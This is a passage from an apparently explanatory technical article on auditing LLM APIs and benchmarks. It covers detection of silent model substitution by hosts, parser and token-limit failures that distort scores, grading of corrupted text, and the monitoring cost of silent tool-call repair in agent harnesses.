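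The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed the details of a change. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the decoded text changed, probably because of a small change to the tokeniser. The method normally can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

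A later test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output text. It searches for short prompts where two tokens are almost tied for the first output token. At temperature zero, such a prompt can produce either token, but a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same one every time. Three samples from each of five prompts gave a score of 0.9 on the same scale, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. In 23 days, the test found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched a model replacement listed in the host's public changelog.

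These tests suit changes that affect every request. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, a round of 15 independent test requests would have had an 89 percent chance of including no misrouted requests.

*API-TAIL* tests for changes that affect only some requests. A user sends 200 ordinary prompts, and a local copy of the claimed model scores how unlikely each reply is. The method adjusts the temperature to allow for the host's settings, then counts the replies that are still very unlikely. When another model secretly answered 10 percent of requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected substitution at that rate, even with 400 requests. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. The company behind the method ran the evaluation, and the test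 needs access to the model's weights, so customers can't use it on Claude or GPT.

Model equality testing detected no 10 percent substitutions in the same evaluation. This doesn't contradict its earlier result of 77.4 percent, because the newer evaluation used mixtures of two models and set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate many legitimate settings. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes existing audits for assuming that a provider never changes its configuration. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detecting compression also depends on the model and the prompt.

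### Format failures that look like inability

A benchmark usually extracts the model's answer with a parser and scores it. If the parser finds no answer, the model gets zero, as it would for a wrong answer. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that its original parser failed on 19.5 percent of responses when the prompt had no worked examples and on 76 percent when it had five. For Llama 3.3 70B, the parser caused a loss of about 0.53 on a 0-to-1 classification score, while the model's real decline was about 0.27.

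Parser failures can reverse the ranking of two models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser failed on 4.9 percent of answers from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on 21.2 percent from the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model could therefore score lower even if it gave more correct answers.

Sileo and Kachler (2026) checked in *CordisBench* whether a token limit had caused a similar error. In this benchmark, models must predict what happens when an agent removes plugins from its own harness. The plugins can depend on one another, and the order in which they shut down can affect the final settings. The questions involve 2 to 32 interactions.

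Gemini 3.7 Flash did badly on the largest problems, but 29 of its responses had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Sileo and Kachler reran only those questions with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and all 29 responses then finished and parsed. These are the scores at 32 interactions:

| Task | Original limit | After the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions hold in every shutdown order? | 20.2% | 71.2% |
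| Which conditions hold in at least one order? | 31.1% | 45.0% |
| What are the final values for a given order? | 79.8% | 84.0% |

The token limit explains much of the poor result on the first task, but far less on the second, where Gemini had scored 100 percent with two interactions. Rerunning the tests with a longer limit could only raise the scores, because truncated answers had already scored zero. The reruns don't show that the model had found the answer before the cutoff. The longer limit may have let it finish reasoning, so a truncated response isn't by itself evidence that the reasoning was intact.

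### Grading broken text apart from wrong answers

A benchmark can also miss corruption when the final answer is right. In *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models*, Paul, Rout and colleagues (2026) tested DiffusionGemma, which refines a block of text over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. They reused some internal results from earlier steps to save computation.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the damage from the simplest form of reuse. Accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems fell from 47.8 to 44.4 percent, a difference of three answers out of 90, but the share of responses with incoherent or looping text rose from 11.1 to 37.8 percent, or from 10 responses to 34.

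A separate model, Qwen3-30B, checked the responses for corruption. Its instructions were to label incoherent text and repetition loops separately, with supporting quotations, and to ignore whether the answer was correct. It was not to flag a response merely for being long, incomplete or missing a final answer, and it could leave a label undecided.

The prompt suits loops and sustained gibberish. It excludes isolated typing errors by design, so it would probably miss a single 极 in a program or one wrong tag in a tool call. Using a judge from another model family is also a sensible precaution, because GPT-5.2's output broke down while it was grading corrupted GPT-5.2 text.

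### Real failures excused as formatting

A parser fault may explain only a few of a model's bad results, though engineers who find one may start to blame the parser for all of them. In *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of models in Korean, only 262 of 5,808 incorrect responses had a missing or invalid answer, so more than 95 percent of the errors would have remained even if all 262 had contained the right answer. The model judged every statement correctly and then selected the wrong set in only three responses.

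GPT-5.6 Luna's results on CordisBench are another example of wrong answers in a valid format. All of its responses to the main questions parsed, but its score for finding conditions that hold in at least one order fell from 91.7 to 14.1 percent as the formal problems grew. DeepSeek V4 Flash also often produced valid lists, but on the larger problems it nearly always listed every condition, which scores 50 percent without any reasoning about the plugins.

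Bad formatting and bad reasoning can also occur together. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, 10 percent of GPT-4o's responses were incomplete or impossible to parse, and such errors became more common as the grids grew. Leaving these responses out would remove many of the hardest questions from the score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and the parser can't read the other 20 answers. Its accuracy is 60 percent if those 20 count as wrong and 75 percent if the evaluator drops them. If five of the unread answers are right, the correct figure is 65 percent.

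The answer key also needs checking. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found that the stored answer contradicted the question in 38 percent of the tasks it could verify. An apparent reasoning error may therefore be a correct answer to the question the model received.

### The cost of silent repair

A harness can often fix a malformed call by removing an unknown field, closing a bracket or asking the model to try again. This helps the user, but it can hide a growing fault from the operator. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and the harness repairs 99 percent of the malformed ones. If the fault rate rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, malformed calls rise from 10 to 200 a day, but visible failures rise only from about one every ten days to two a day.

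Some repairs also change what a call does. If 1 percent of the repairs in this example are wrong, about two incorrect actions run each day without raising an error. Adding the closing bracket to a truncated file edit would be one such mistake.

Even a successful retry uses extra tokens and time, so it should still count as a fault in the monitoring data. This includes Claude Code's automatic requests for a missing call.

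An operator can keep the benefits of repair by saving the original call beside the repaired one and counting repairs by model version, host and tool. A sudden rise would trigger an investigation even if users had noticed nothing. If the intended action is unclear, the harness should reject the call. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* takes this approach with a tool that either delivers a call in a form the faulty stage can't alter or doesn't run the call.
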